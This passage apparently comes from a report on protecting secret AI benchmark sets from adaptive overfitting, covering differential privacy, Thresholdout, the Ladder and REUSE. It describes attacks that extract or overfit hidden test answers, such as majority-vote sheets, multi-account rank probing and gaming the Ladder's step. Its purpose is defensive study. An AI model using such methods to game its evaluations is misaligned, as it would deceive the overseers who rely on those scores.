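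The evaluator can do better by adding a small random amount to each score before releasing it. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of tasks then needs to grow only with the square root of $k$, apart from logarithmic factors. The noise hides the tiny differences between sheets that the attack adds up. (A later section explains how this works and describes Thresholdout, a practical method based on it.)

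| How the developer gets scores | Tasks needed for $k$ scores at fixed accuracy | Going from 100 scores to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores, all models fixed in advance | Order $\log k$ | About 1.6 times as many tasks |
| Exact scores, models chosen in the light of earlier scores | Order $k$ in the worst case | 100 times as many |
| Noisy scores, models chosen in the light of earlier scores | Order $\sqrt{k}$, apart from logarithmic factors | At least 10 times as many |

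These rates describe growth and leave out constant factors, which can be large, so they don't provide a guarantee for a set of 120 tasks. Even with twenty models fixed in advance, 5-point accuracy required more than 1,200 tasks.

### Can any method beat the square root?

Because the number of tasks the noisy method needs grows as $\sqrt{k}$ for $k$ adaptive questions, $n$ tasks can support roughly $n^2$ questions. Practical methods can't do much better in general. Hardt and Ullman proved in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (2014) that no computationally efficient method can stay accurate for more than about $n^3$ adaptive questions. Steinke and Ullman lowered that limit to order $n^2$ in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014), matching what the noisy method achieves.

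Both proofs construct an attacker who knows the whole population of tasks but does not know which $n$ of them the evaluator holds. In Hardt and Ullman's version, the attacker asks questions in rounds of about $n^2$, and each round forms a fingerprinting code, a scheme originally designed to trace pirated films. A film company could give every buyer a copy with slightly different marks, so that the marks in a pirated copy reveal at least one of the buyers behind it. The evaluator's answers correspond to the pirated copy, and if they are accurate, the attacker can use them to identify one of the tasks the evaluator holds.

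The attacker leaves that task out of later questions and repeats the procedure. After almost $n$ rounds, or about $n^3$ questions, the evaluator can base its answers on only the handful of tasks the attacker hasn't identified. The attacker can then easily find a question that the evaluator gets badly wrong. Steinke and Ullman reduce the number of questions by a factor of $n$ by using a code that adapts as it goes, much as a television company could cut off each pirate's subscription as soon as it identified the pirate.

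The efficient version of each result assumes that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them. The attacker needs them to encrypt the questions, so that the evaluator can read how a question applies to its own tasks but not to the rest of the population. The results also require far more possible tasks than $n$, which is easily true of written prompts.

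An evaluator with unlimited computing power could answer far more questions if each task had a short enough description. Dwork and colleagues give a method for doing this, but its running time grows with the number of possible tasks, which makes it infeasible for tasks written in ordinary text. Steinke and Ullman show that even unlimited computing does not help when a task's description runs to order $n^2$ bits, where $n$ is the number of tasks. For 120 tasks, ignoring the constant factor, that is 14,400 bits, or about a page of plain text.

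These theorems show that no practical method can guarantee accurate answers to everyone indefinitely. They don't predict how quickly a secret set becomes unreliable, because no real developer knows the whole population of tasks and asks encrypted questions about it. They also assume that the evaluator must answer every question accurately. Blum and Hardt avoid this requirement with the Ladder, a leaderboard that reports a new score only when it is clearly better than the previous best.

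### What happened to ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had been testing models on the same ImageNet images for almost ten years, and they had used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, just as heavily. If the worst case were typical, much of the apparent progress on both would have been adaptive overfitting.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new pictures from the same collection as the originals. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 photographs from Flickr, uploaded in about the same period as the originals, and hired online workers to check them under nearly the same instructions. They then ran a wide range of old and new models on both the original and the new test sets.

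Every model did worse on the new images. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2% for the best model and from 56.5% to 44.0% for AlexNet, a model from 2012. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 98.4% to 95.5% for the best model and from 85.6% to 73.1% for one of the oldest methods. With 10,000 new photographs, chance could explain about 1 point of the ImageNet drop.

The remaining explanations are that researchers overfitted their models to the old images or that the new images are harder. If overfitting were the cause, later models should have lost more accuracy on the new images, because they came out of more years of tuning on the same test. But the newer models lost slightly less than the older ones, and the ranking hardly changed. From AlexNet to the best model, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the old ImageNet images and by 28.2 points on the new ones.

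Part of that advantage comes from the percentage scale, on which scores bunch up near 100%. Recht and colleagues also plot their results on a scale based on the normal curve, which spreads out the high scores. On that scale, the best and the oldest CIFAR-10 models mentioned above lose almost exactly the same amount, and the best ImageNet model loses slightly more than AlexNet. So the newer models probably weren't much more robust than the old ones, but there is little sign they overfitted more.

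The difficulty of the images is the more likely cause. When choosing the new ImageNet photographs, Recht and colleagues tried three rules based on how many workers had agreed that a photograph belonged in its category. Average accuracy on the photographs that most workers accepted was 2.1 points higher than on the original test, while accuracy on photographs matched as closely as possible to the originals was 11.8 points lower. All three sets were correctly labelled and came from the same pool, so a seemingly minor choice about data cleaning changed average accuracy by about 14 points.

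Their study can't rule out overfitting that inflates every model's score by about the same amount. To do so, they would have needed a second test set drawn at random from the same collection as the first and hidden from the start, and they knew of none. An evaluator who builds a secret set can easily create one by writing 240 tasks, choosing 120 at random for use and locking the rest away. Any later gap between scores on the two halves would be due to chance or to use, because neither half was harder by design.

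### Kaggle's hidden rankings

Kaggle competitions come close to that arrangement. Contestants submit predictions repeatedly, and a public leaderboard shows their scores on one part of the hidden answers. When the contest closes, the organisers rank everyone on a previously unused part. A large drop from the public score to the final one would suggest overfitting.

Dwork and colleagues wrote in 2015 that such comparisons frequently revealed significant overfitting, citing blog posts and forum discussions. In 2019, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* more systematically compared the public and final results of over a hundred Kaggle competitions held over several years, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Forum complaints probably gave a skewed picture, since contestants are more likely to write about a drop in their score than about a score that held up.

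One example that Blum and Hardt examined is a Kaggle contest to predict the quality of photographs. The 200 teams made 1,830 submissions, and Kaggle used 3,600 answers for the public ranking and 8,400 for the final one. The leading entries tended to do slightly better on the final answers than on the public ones, the reverse of what overfitting would produce. Random variation in difficulty between the two sets of answers was enough to explain the difference.

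### Why ordinary use did so little damage

Contestants had good reason not to attack the leaderboard, because the public scores did not decide who won. But even honest reuse of a test could have done more harm than these studies found, and researchers have proposed several reasons why it did not.

Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared every pair of 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. Models of the same accuracy would have agreed on only 62% if they had made their mistakes independently. For 27.8% of the images, all 66 models were right, and for another 4.7%, all 66 were wrong. Those images affect every model's score equally, so they can't help one model beat another by luck.

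Mania and colleagues also calculated how many models one could test on the 50,000 images while keeping every score within 1 point of its true value, with 95% confidence. The standard bound allows about 257,000 models, and taking the models' similarity into account allows about four times as many. That calculation assumes that researchers fix the models in advance. Mania and colleagues prove that similarity can help with adaptive choices too, but only if all the models that a researcher might have gone on to test are also similar.

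ImageNet's 1,000 categories probably helped too, for the reason Feldman and colleagues give. Researchers may also have paid attention only to clear improvements in the score, which Blum and Hardt suggest amounts to following the Ladder's rule without knowing it. Allouah and Duchi warn that this protection can weaken when a leaderboard ranks models by several criteria, though they leave open how often this happens in ordinary development.

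For secret task sets, the size of ImageNet may matter more than any of these. When models are about 76% accurate, choosing the best of twenty equally good, independent ones on 50,000 images inflates the winner's score by less than 0.4 points. The same choice on 120 tasks inflated it by 8.5 points. Feldman and colleagues suppose that hundreds of published results and thousands of unpublished trials have used the ImageNet test. A total of 5,000 would mean one score for every ten images, a ratio that a set of 120 tasks reaches after 12 scores.

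ARC Prize's 38 recent entries far exceed that ratio on its semi-private set. This is less of a concern because the scores were spread over 14 developers, mostly for finished models, and nobody could use them to choose among hundreds of experimental versions. But the ImageNet and Kaggle studies are poor evidence that a small set would stay reliable under heavy use during development, because their tests had thousands of examples.

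### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Public leaderboards for language models give developers a stronger motive to select by score, because a high rank brings publicity and customers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that Chatbot Arena made such selection easy. There, users write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The votes determine each model's rating.

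Singh and colleagues reported that a few companies could test many unreleased variants on Chatbot Arena and publish only the results they liked. They identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Chatbot Arena's ratings don't translate directly into percentages, but the earlier calculation suggests that the best of 27 equally good, independent variants would score about 9 percentage points too high on a 120-task test.

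LMArena, which runs the site, disputed the analysis. It said that it invited every developer to submit models, and that it wasn't treating developers unfairly if some chose to submit more tests than others. That is a reasonable answer to the charge of favouritism, if smaller developers really could have had as many tests. It doesn't address selection bias, which would arise even if every company tested 27 variants. The ranking might then be fair, but all the scores would be too high to use for calibration.

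Chatbot Arena has one advantage over a fixed secret set, which is that its users keep writing new prompts. The votes a model receives after release therefore work much like fresh tasks. If the rating relies mainly on those votes, the effect of the luck that helped a variant win the private round gradually disappears. On a fixed set of 120 tasks, a score inflated by luck stays inflated until the evaluator writes new tasks.

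## How can one held-out set answer many questions safely?

An evaluator can reuse a secret set more safely by making its scores less exact. In the voting attack on 1,000 yes/no tasks, the attacker gained 10 points by adding up differences of about one point between random answer sheets. If the evaluator adds a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points to each score, the attacker often inverts the wrong sheets. The average advantage of a sheet falls from 1.26 points to 0.38, and the final gap falls from 10 points to 3. The attacker then needs about 1,100 sheets instead of 100 to get back to 10 points. But honest developers get noisier scores too, so the evaluator needs a way to work out how much noise is enough.

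### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much any single data point can change what is released. Cryptographers and statisticians developed it for data about people, so that a hospital could, for example, publish averages without revealing whether a particular patient was ill. In a secret task set, each task is a data point.

Imagine two evaluators whose sets are identical except for one task. Both test the same model and publish a noisy score. If nobody can tell from the score which set produced it, the score reveals almost nothing about the task that differs. Formally, a randomised procedure $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one task and any collection $E$ of possible outputs,

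$$\Pr[A(S) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(S') \in E] + \delta$$

If $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, swapping one task can make any result at most 10.5% more likely, because $e^{0.1}$ is about 1.105. For example, if the chance of reporting a score above 55% is 20% with one set, it is at most 22.1% with the other. A positive $\delta$ allows small exceptions to this limit, and in practice $\delta$ is tiny.

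Exact scores never meet this definition. With 120 tasks, swapping one can raise the count of correct answers from 60 to 61, so a report of "61" goes from impossible to certain. The usual remedy is to add Laplace noise, which centres the reported accuracy on the exact one and makes a result less probable by a factor of $e$ for every distance $b$ from that centre. Swapping one of $n$ tasks moves the centre by at most $1/n$, which changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most $e^{1/(nb)}$, so $\varepsilon = 1/(nb)$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a set of 10,000 tasks needs noise with $b = 0.1$ percentage points, and a set of 120 needs $b = 8.3$ percentage points.

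The survey *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) gives two properties that make differential privacy convenient when later questions depend on earlier answers, one of which is that it survives post-processing. Whatever a developer does with a private score, such as retraining a model or combining it with other scores, reveals no more about the tasks than the score did, as long as the developer has no other access to them.

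The other is composition, which lets the evaluator add up the losses from separate releases. A hundred scores with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ each have a total $\varepsilon$ of at most 1. For many small releases, the simple sum is a looser bound than necessary. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a tighter bound that grows roughly with the square root of the number of releases. For ten thousand scores with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ each, the total is at most 10 by the simple sum, but at most 0.54 by the tighter bound if the evaluator accepts a $\delta$ of one in a million. The square root in the previous section's estimate for noisy scores comes from this bound.

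### Why it prevents overfitting

If no single task can noticeably change the scores, it can't noticeably change the developer's choice of model either.

If a developer chooses a model using only private scores on a secret set $S$, with a total privacy loss of $\varepsilon$, the model's expected score on $S$ is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its expected score on fresh tasks. *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (Jung, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) credits the basic observation to the computer scientist Frank McSherry. The argument compares $S$ with a set in which the evaluator has replaced any one task $x$ with a different task. By post-processing, the developer's choice is itself private, so the chance of choosing a model that solves $x$ is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times what it would have been with the other set. The bound follows because $x$ is not in the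 other set and so counts as a fresh task there.

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a developer whose models average 50% on fresh tasks can expect at most 55.3% on the secret set, however many models it has tried. But this limits only the average gap between the two scores. A procedure could still occasionally return a very inaccurate score, and an evaluator would rather know that every score it returns is probably right.

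### The transfer theorem

The *transfer theorem* gives that stronger assurance. If a procedure is differentially private and its answers are close to the true scores on the secret set, its answers are also close to what the models would score on the whole population of tasks. In their earlier paper on adaptive analysis, Dwork and colleagues proved a version in which answering $k$ adaptive questions to within $\tau$ takes, apart from logarithmic factors, on the order of

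$$\frac{\sqrt{k}}{\tau^{2.5}}$$

tasks. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, reduced the denominator to $\tau^2$. For an accuracy of 5 points, that divides the requirement by about 4.5, leaving constants aside. Even a single question needs on the order of $1/\tau^2$ tasks, so no method can improve on that part of the formula. Bassily and colleagues sum up their theorem as "stable algorithms cannot be wrong without realizing it". Here "stable" means differentially private, and an algorithm is "wrong" when its answers are far from the truth about the population.

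Jung and colleagues found a simpler proof with smaller constants. Suppose that, except with probability $\beta$, every answer is within $\alpha$ of the model's score on the secret set, and that the whole exchange is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-private. Then for any positive $c$ and $d$,

$$\Pr\big[\text{some answer is off by more than } \alpha + (e^{\varepsilon}-1) + c + 2d\big] \le \frac{\beta}{c} + \frac{\delta}{d}$$

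where "off" means different from the true score on the population. The $\alpha$ comes mostly from the noise, and $e^{\varepsilon}-1$ from what the answers reveal about the tasks. Adding noise raises the first and lowers the second, so the evaluator has to find the best compromise.

The proof uses a thought experiment. After returning all its scores, the evaluator secretly replaces its set with one drawn at random from all the sets that could have produced the same scores. Nobody outside could notice the change, so if the returned scores are reliably close to the actual scores on the secret set, they must also be close to the average score across all those possible sets. Differential privacy then ensures that this average is close to the average score on the whole population of tasks, because the returned scores hardly narrow down which tasks the evaluator holds.

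### Thresholdout, line by line

Adding noise to every score spends privacy even when a developer asks about a model that hasn't overfitted at all. Thresholdout, the method in the later paper by Dwork and colleagues, spends it only when there is something to correct. It needs an open dataset, which the developer can use freely, and a held-out one. The evaluator sets a threshold $T$, a noise level $\sigma$ and a budget $B$, and the program then works as follows:

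1. It draws Laplace noise of scale $2\sigma$ and adds it to $T$ to get a noisy threshold.
2. When a developer submits a model, the program checks the budget. If $B$ is below 1, it gives no answer.
3. Otherwise it scores the model on both datasets, draws new noise of scale $4\sigma$, adds this to the noisy threshold and compares the result with the difference between the two scores.
4. If the difference is no larger, it returns the open score and leaves the budget alone.
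5. If the difference is larger, it returns the held-out score plus noise of scale $\sigma$, subtracts 1 from $B$ and draws a new noisy threshold.

Say $T$ is 4 points, $\sigma$ is 0.2 points and $B$ is 5. One model scores 71% on the open data and 69% on the held-out data. The difference of 2 points is almost certainly below the noisy threshold, so the developer gets back 71%. Another model scores 78% and 66%. The developer gets back something like 66.3%, and the budget falls to 4.

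The developer can compute the open score itself, so it learns only that the two scores roughly agree from an answer of 71%. That is why Thresholdout can answer a number of questions exponential in the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of questions that reveal overfitting stays below about the square of that size. The noise in the threshold also matters, because without it a developer could change a model's answers one at a time and find exactly where the response flips, which would reveal the held-out score to within one task.

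Dwork and colleagues prove that the whole exchange is differentially private with

$$\varepsilon = \frac{2B}{\sigma n}, \qquad \delta = 0$$

where $n$ is the number of held-out tasks. Half of this pays for the comparisons and half for the noisy scores. The number of questions doesn't appear, because answers in step 4 are free. With 10,000 tasks, $\sigma$ at 1 point and a budget of 5, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. To get the same $\varepsilon$ from 120 tasks and a budget of 1, $\sigma$ would have to be almost 17 points, and the noise in the comparison would have a scale of 67 points. (For budgets above roughly a hundred, a second bound, which grows with $\sqrt{B}$ and allows a small $\delta$, is better.)

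When the budget runs out, Thresholdout returns no more answers, even about models whose two scores agree. The evaluator then needs new tasks, and can't refill the budget and reuse the old ones, because the privacy losses add up.

### A test on pure noise

Dwork and colleagues tried Thresholdout on simulated data. They generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 numerical attributes each, gave every example a random label of plus or minus one, and split them into an open half and a held-out half. Nothing predicted the labels, so no classifier could be more than 50% accurate on new data.

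Their simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlations with the label had the same sign in both halves and were at least one standard deviation from zero in each. About one attribute in twenty passes that test by luck, which makes roughly 500. The analyst then let the strongest ones vote on each label. With 500 attributes, the classifier scored over 63% on both the open half and the held-out half, which was supposed to catch this kind of mistake. As in the voting attack, the analyst had used the held-out data to help choose the attributes.

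When the analyst could use the held-out half only through Thresholdout, with a threshold of 4 points, overfitting to that half almost disappeared, and the reported accuracy was right to within about 4 points. In another simulation, 20 of the attributes carried a weak signal, enough for an ideal classifier to reach about 61% accuracy. The analyst still found a good classifier despite the noise Thresholdout adds.

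The experiment is encouraging, but the proof doesn't cover its settings. Dwork and colleagues used Gaussian noise instead of Laplace noise, with a lower threshold and less noise than their proof requires. To guarantee that Thresholdout answers 100 questions to within 10 points, with 95% confidence and a budget of only one correction, the proof requires about 1.4 million held-out examples.

### Public practice tasks and a secret holdout

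In AI testing, the open data would be a public set of practice tasks, and the held-out data would be a secret set. When a developer submits a new model, they get back its score on the public tasks if that score is close to its score on the secret ones. If the model has overfitted to the practice tasks, they get the model's secret score with random noise added.

The theorem's guarantee holds for any open dataset, even if the public tasks come from a different population than the secret ones. But each mismatch uses up some of the budget, and mismatches could be common in practice. Public tasks leak into training data, and slightly different rules for selecting tasks can change their difficulty. In the ERNIE and ImageNet examples, each of these effects exceeded 10 points. With gaps of that size and a budget of 5, Thresholdout would correct the scores of five models and then stop answering, whether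 or not anyone had overfitted to the secret set.

Dwork and colleagues point out that Thresholdout works with any estimate of a model's score in place of the public one, so an evaluator who knows that the public tasks are about 8 points easier can subtract 8 from the public score before comparing it with the held-out score. The evaluator can also use the one-sided version, which reacts only when the public score looks too high. Neither adjustment helps much if some models have memorised the public tasks and others haven't, because no single correction then fits them all.

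### How many questions can a set support?

The simplest safe method is to split the secret set into separate lots and use each lot for only one model. This wastes tasks, but it needs no added noise, and developers cannot adapt to tasks they will meet again. More complex methods should at least perform better than this baseline.

*Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2020) derives tighter bounds for a method that adds Gaussian noise to every score. The table uses the paper's bound to estimate how many models an evaluator can test while keeping every score within 10 points of the truth, with 95% confidence. The other two columns use the standard bound for independent tasks from the previous section.

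| Secret tasks | Exact scores, all models fixed in advance | A separate lot of tasks for each model | Noisy scores, models chosen in the light of earlier scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | About 12 million | 3 | 0 |
| 10,000 | Practically unlimited | 28 | At most 6 |

These bounds are cautious, so the row for 120 tasks makes a set of that size look slightly worse than it is. The ordinary error bar for a single score near 50% on 120 tasks is about 9 points either way, which is small enough to answer one question. Splitting the set into even two groups of 60 would widen the error bars to about 13 points either way for each group.

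The zeros for noisy scores come from a part of the bound that no choice of noise can reduce. For $n$ tasks and a failure probability $\beta$, the guaranteed error is always larger than

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n\beta}}$$

which at 95% confidence is 29 points for 120 tasks, exactly 10 for 1,000 and about 3 for 10,000. The figure of 6 is probably too generous as well. It follows from the formula as published, but the term for the noise there is half of what the paper's own bound on Gaussian noise implies. With that corrected, 10,000 tasks support only 2 questions.

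Either way, separate lots are better at all three sizes. Adding noise becomes better only at several tens of thousands of tasks, because its constants are poor, although its advantage grows with the square of the number of tasks. Jung and colleagues call this a major reason the research has had "little impact on practice".

### Results beyond the worst case

These bounds have to hold against a developer who is trying as hard as possible to overfit. Real developers are less hostile, and accuracy can then be much better than the bounds guarantee. Rogers and colleagues simulated up to 40,000 questions, most of them random. The questions that combined earlier answers in order to overfit came only at perfect-square positions (4th, 9th, 16th and so on), so they grew rarer over time. With more than 5,000 examples, Thresholdout answered all 40,000 to within 10 points, although the theory guaranteed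 nothing useful at that size.

An evaluator could not rely on this result directly, since the simulation knew the true answers and an evaluator doesn't. Rogers and colleagues therefore propose *Guess and Check*, which checks optimistic guesses on a further held-out set. It works in three steps:

1. Some other method, which can be Thresholdout, guesses a score and a margin of error, such as 64% plus or minus 5 points.
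2. The program computes the score on the further held-out set, which has a margin of its own, say 3 points. If the two scores differ by no more than 2 points, the guess must be right whenever the held-out margin is, and the program releases it.
3. If they differ by more, the program releases a rounded version of the held-out score. It also uses wider held-out margins from then on, because the failure has revealed something about the set.

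Guess and Check resembles Thresholdout, but it also gives the developer a margin of error that is valid even if nobody can prove anything about the guessing method. In the simulations, it did better than splitting the examples into separate lots when there were about 2,000 or more examples. In one run with 30,000 examples, only 4 of 40,000 guesses failed the check, and the guaranteed margins were almost always within a factor of two of the actual error.

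For a few thousand short questions, Guess and Check looks like the most promising of these methods. It depends on good guesses, and bad ones use up the held-out set much as mismatches use up Thresholdout's budget. It doesn't help with 120 long tasks, where even the first margin is about 9 points.

### Returning only a decision

An evaluator can also limit what it reveals by giving a yes or no instead of a score. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI agents that rewrite their own code or settings and keep the changes that raise a test score. Under the paper's method, REUSE, the agent learns only which proposed changes, if any, it may adopt.

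REUSE counts possible histories instead of adding noise. If an agent proposes one change per round and has had 3 accepted in 9 rounds, there are 84 possible orders of acceptances and rejections. Each order determines the agent's next proposal, whatever tasks are in the secret set. The evaluator can therefore treat the next test as one of 84 tests fixed in advance, and set the standard of evidence high enough to cover them all. Over the whole run, the chance of accepting even one change that isn't a real improvement stays below a chosen level, such as 5%.

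Sun and colleagues tested this on a standard classification problem, predicting forest types from map data. A small language model proposed up to eight changes per round for 200 rounds, and the evaluation set had 2,000 or 10,000 examples. Under the other selection rules they tried, up to 20.7% of accepted changes were false improvements. Under REUSE, none were, and the final system was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative.

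On a small set, the standard of evidence soon becomes impossible to meet. Suppose the old and new versions of a model get different results on 18 of 120 tasks, and the evaluator allows a 5% chance of error. In the first round, the new version must do better on at least 15 of these 18 tasks. By the tenth round, after three acceptances, doing better on all 18 would not be enough. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a more cautious scheme that collects a fresh sample for every proposed change, which avoids this problem if new tasks are easy to produce.

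### Obstacles to using it

No AI evaluator seems to have announced using Thresholdout on a secret task set. The nearest case may be in medical imaging, where Gossmann, Pezeshk and Sahiner (2018) adapted it for test data that developers reuse. Rogers and colleagues note that the guarantees there need "unrealistically large" datasets.

The size of the test set is probably the main obstacle for AI evaluators too. ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set and FrontierMath's hardest tier are both far too small, and long agent tasks can take an expert days to write, so writing 10,000 of them is impractical. Adding noise to scores would also be awkward to explain in public. Two models a point apart could swap ranks because of a random draw, and a developer who lost first place that way would have reason to complain.

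Adding noise to only some scores gives little protection. If an evaluator returns noisy scores during development but publishes exact scores for finished models, the guarantee doesn't cover the exact scores, and developers can use them when building their next models. Reporting separate scores for coding, mathematics and safety also reveals more than reporting one total. Allouah and Duchi combine differential privacy with a leaderboard for such cases, but the number of tasks their method needs can grow exponentially with the number of criteria.

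Differential privacy also does not protect prompts that have already reached a developer's servers. A developer who kept them and worked out the answers could score its own models exactly, without using any of the evaluator's budget. So the methods in this section make most sense when the evaluator runs the model on its own machines, or has good reason to believe the provider keeps no copy.

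## How much should a leaderboard reveal about each score?

An evaluator can protect a secret set of tasks by adding noise to the scores or by showing fewer of them. Developers in a competition mostly want to know whether a new model beats their previous best, an idea the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the leaderboard principle. If the evaluator answers only that question, developers learn much less about the tasks.

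### The Ladder on five submissions

The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for machine learning competitions, shows each developer one score. The evaluator chooses a step size, and the displayed score changes only when a new submission beats it by more than one step. The Ladder then shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it shows the old score again, whether the submission was slightly better or much worse.

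Suppose the step is 2 points and a developer submits five models:

| Submission | Score on the secret set | Score needed to change the display | Displayed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.4% | Any | 60% |
| 2 | 61.7% | More than 62% | 60% |
| 3 | 58.9% | More than 62% | 60% |
| 4 | 62.6% | More than 62% | 62% |
| 5 | 63.8% | More than 64% | 62% |

The developer can't tell that submission 2 beat submission 1, or that submission 3 was the worst. They might well discard submission 5, even though it has the highest score. This drawback is small, because a single score on 1,000 tasks has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so submission 5's lead of 1.2 points over submission 4 could easily be luck.

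The Ladder works well against the majority-vote attack, which depends on learning whether each random answer sheet scored above half. Under the Ladder, the attacker learns only which sheets set a new record. Each record makes the next one harder to set, so 100 random sheets produce about five records on average. When Blum and Hardt ran the attack on 4,000 hidden labels, the Ladder's error was no larger than luck alone would produce among that many random submissions.

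### Why the Ladder escapes the general limit

The hardness results of Hardt, Steinke and Ullman apply to an evaluator who must return an accurate score for every model. The Ladder guarantees only that the displayed score stays close to the true score of the best model so far. Blum and Hardt define the *leaderboard error* as the largest difference between those two scores at any point in the contest.

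With a step of 2 points, the display can rise only about 50 times, however many models the developer submits. A list of the submissions that changed the display, with the new scores, therefore records everything the developer has learned. Only so many lists of this kind are possible, so the evaluator can count them, as REUSE counts histories, and treat all the models that could follow from them as fixed in advance. For $k$ submissions and $n$ tasks, this gives, up to a constant factor,

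$$\text{leaderboard error} \lesssim \left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

With exact scores, the error can grow as $\sqrt{k/n}$. No method can do better than about $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, even for models fixed in advance. Hardt's *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) came closer to that limit with a randomised version of the Ladder, whose error shrinks as $n^{-0.4}$. For 10,000 tasks, ignoring constants and logarithms, the error would be 4.6 points with the Ladder, 2.5 with the randomised version and 1 at the limit.

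The constants in the Ladder's error bound determine how many tasks it needs to be useful. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) simplified the Ladder and proved a slightly tighter bound. With 10,000 tasks and scores rounded to the nearest 10 points, that bound allows 32 submissions if every displayed score must be within 10 points of the truth, with 95% confidence. Separate lots of tasks allow 28. With 20,000 tasks, the Ladder allows about 3,000 submissions and separate lots allow 52. With 1,000 tasks, the Ladder guarantees nothing useful.

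Zheng estimates that an error of 1 point requires a million examples, and asks whether a competition with that much data should use it for training instead. The estimate leaves out the logarithm and the constants, and including them raises the requirement to about 11 million examples for 100 submissions.

The Ladder also suits competitions better than safety testing. A safety institute needs a score for every model it examines, including cheap ones that set no record, and a calibration check needs one particular model's score regardless of how other models scored.

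### A test on real submissions

Choosing the step in advance is awkward, so Blum and Hardt also describe a version that calculates the step from the results. It compares the new submission with the best previous one task by task, and accepts the new one if its lead exceeds one standard error of the difference. If the two submissions get different results on 18 of 120 tasks, the new one must do better on at least 12 of those 18. REUSE would require 15 in its first round.

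They replayed 1,785 submissions from Kaggle's photo-quality contest through this version, and the rankings hardly changed. Within the top ten, sixth and eighth place swapped in the final ranking, and fifth to seventh changed order in the public one. Most of the top ten were too close to separate anyway. After a correction for multiple comparisons, only two of the other nine differed significantly from the leader.

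The replay is good evidence that the Ladder does little harm to a ranking, but weak evidence that it prevents overfitting, because this contest had little overfitting. The contestants had also seen ordinary Kaggle scores when they made these submissions, so the replay can't show how they would have worked with less feedback.

### Ways around the Ladder

A developer's first submission always gets a score, so someone who opens a new account for every submission sees every score. Zheng proves that if one participant holds $M$ accounts, it is enough for the number of tasks to grow in proportion to

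$$\frac{M \log k}{\varepsilon^3}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error the evaluator will accept. With 10,000 tasks and 100 submissions from one account, the guaranteed error is about 11 points. Raising the number of submissions to 10,000 increases it only to 13, but spreading the original 100 over ten accounts doubles it to 22. This is an upper bound, so a real attacker may achieve less.

Public AI leaderboards have the same weakness even when nobody cheats. Most give every named model its own score, so a developer who submits a new version under a new name has, in effect, opened a new account. Blum and Hardt suggest running a separate Ladder for each rank instead of each team, an approach that doesn't depend on who owns which account.

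Exact ranks leak information too. Zheng describes an attacker with two accounts on a leaderboard that shows ranks but no scores. The attacker submits random answers from one account, then changes a single answer and submits the result from the other. Whichever account ranks higher has the right answer to that task. By repeating this, the attacker can work through the whole test, so the evaluator has to show nearby competitors as tied.

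The self-adjusting Ladder has a further weakness, because its standard error shrinks when two submissions are almost identical. If an attacker changes two wrong answers to right ones, the lead is two tasks and the standard error is only about 1.4, so the program accepts the change. Zheng shows that an attacker can climb steadily this way and recommends a fixed step.

Very small test sets are vulnerable even to someone with one account. In *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) simulated a contest with 120 examples, about a third of them used for the leaderboard, and 1,000 variables that predicted nothing. The attacker submitted a model for each variable, kept the last one that changed the displayed error, and tried adding each of the others to it. After ten rounds, or almost 10,000 submissions, the displayed error was about 40% of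 the error from always guessing the average, though the model would have been useless on new data. Their remedy, LadderBoot, averages the score over random resamples of the test data, which hides the small differences the attacker needs.

### What honest developers lose

Less feedback could slow honest work, but the evidence so far is encouraging. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested AI agents that write and run machine learning experiments. The agents worked with eight datasets on problems such as classifying images and training a small language model. Some saw the full score of each model they built, while others learned only whether it beat the best so far. On all eight datasets, the agents with yes/no feedback did as well or slightly better on unseen data.

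Bertran and colleagues also stopped each run after 50 submissions or seven improvements. With 5,000 test examples, the basic guarantee then has a margin of 4.7 points, and a tighter formula for classification reduced the margins to between 0.6 and 2.5 points. Scores on the reused and unseen data differed by at most 1.9 points. Limiting improvements therefore makes the guarantee much more useful, but only on a large test set, because the basic margin on 120 tasks would be 30 points.

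Their agents were also looking for fairly large gains, such as those from a better architecture. A team refining a finished language model may care about a gain of half a point, which a yes/no answer on a small set can't reliably detect.

### Several ways to be best

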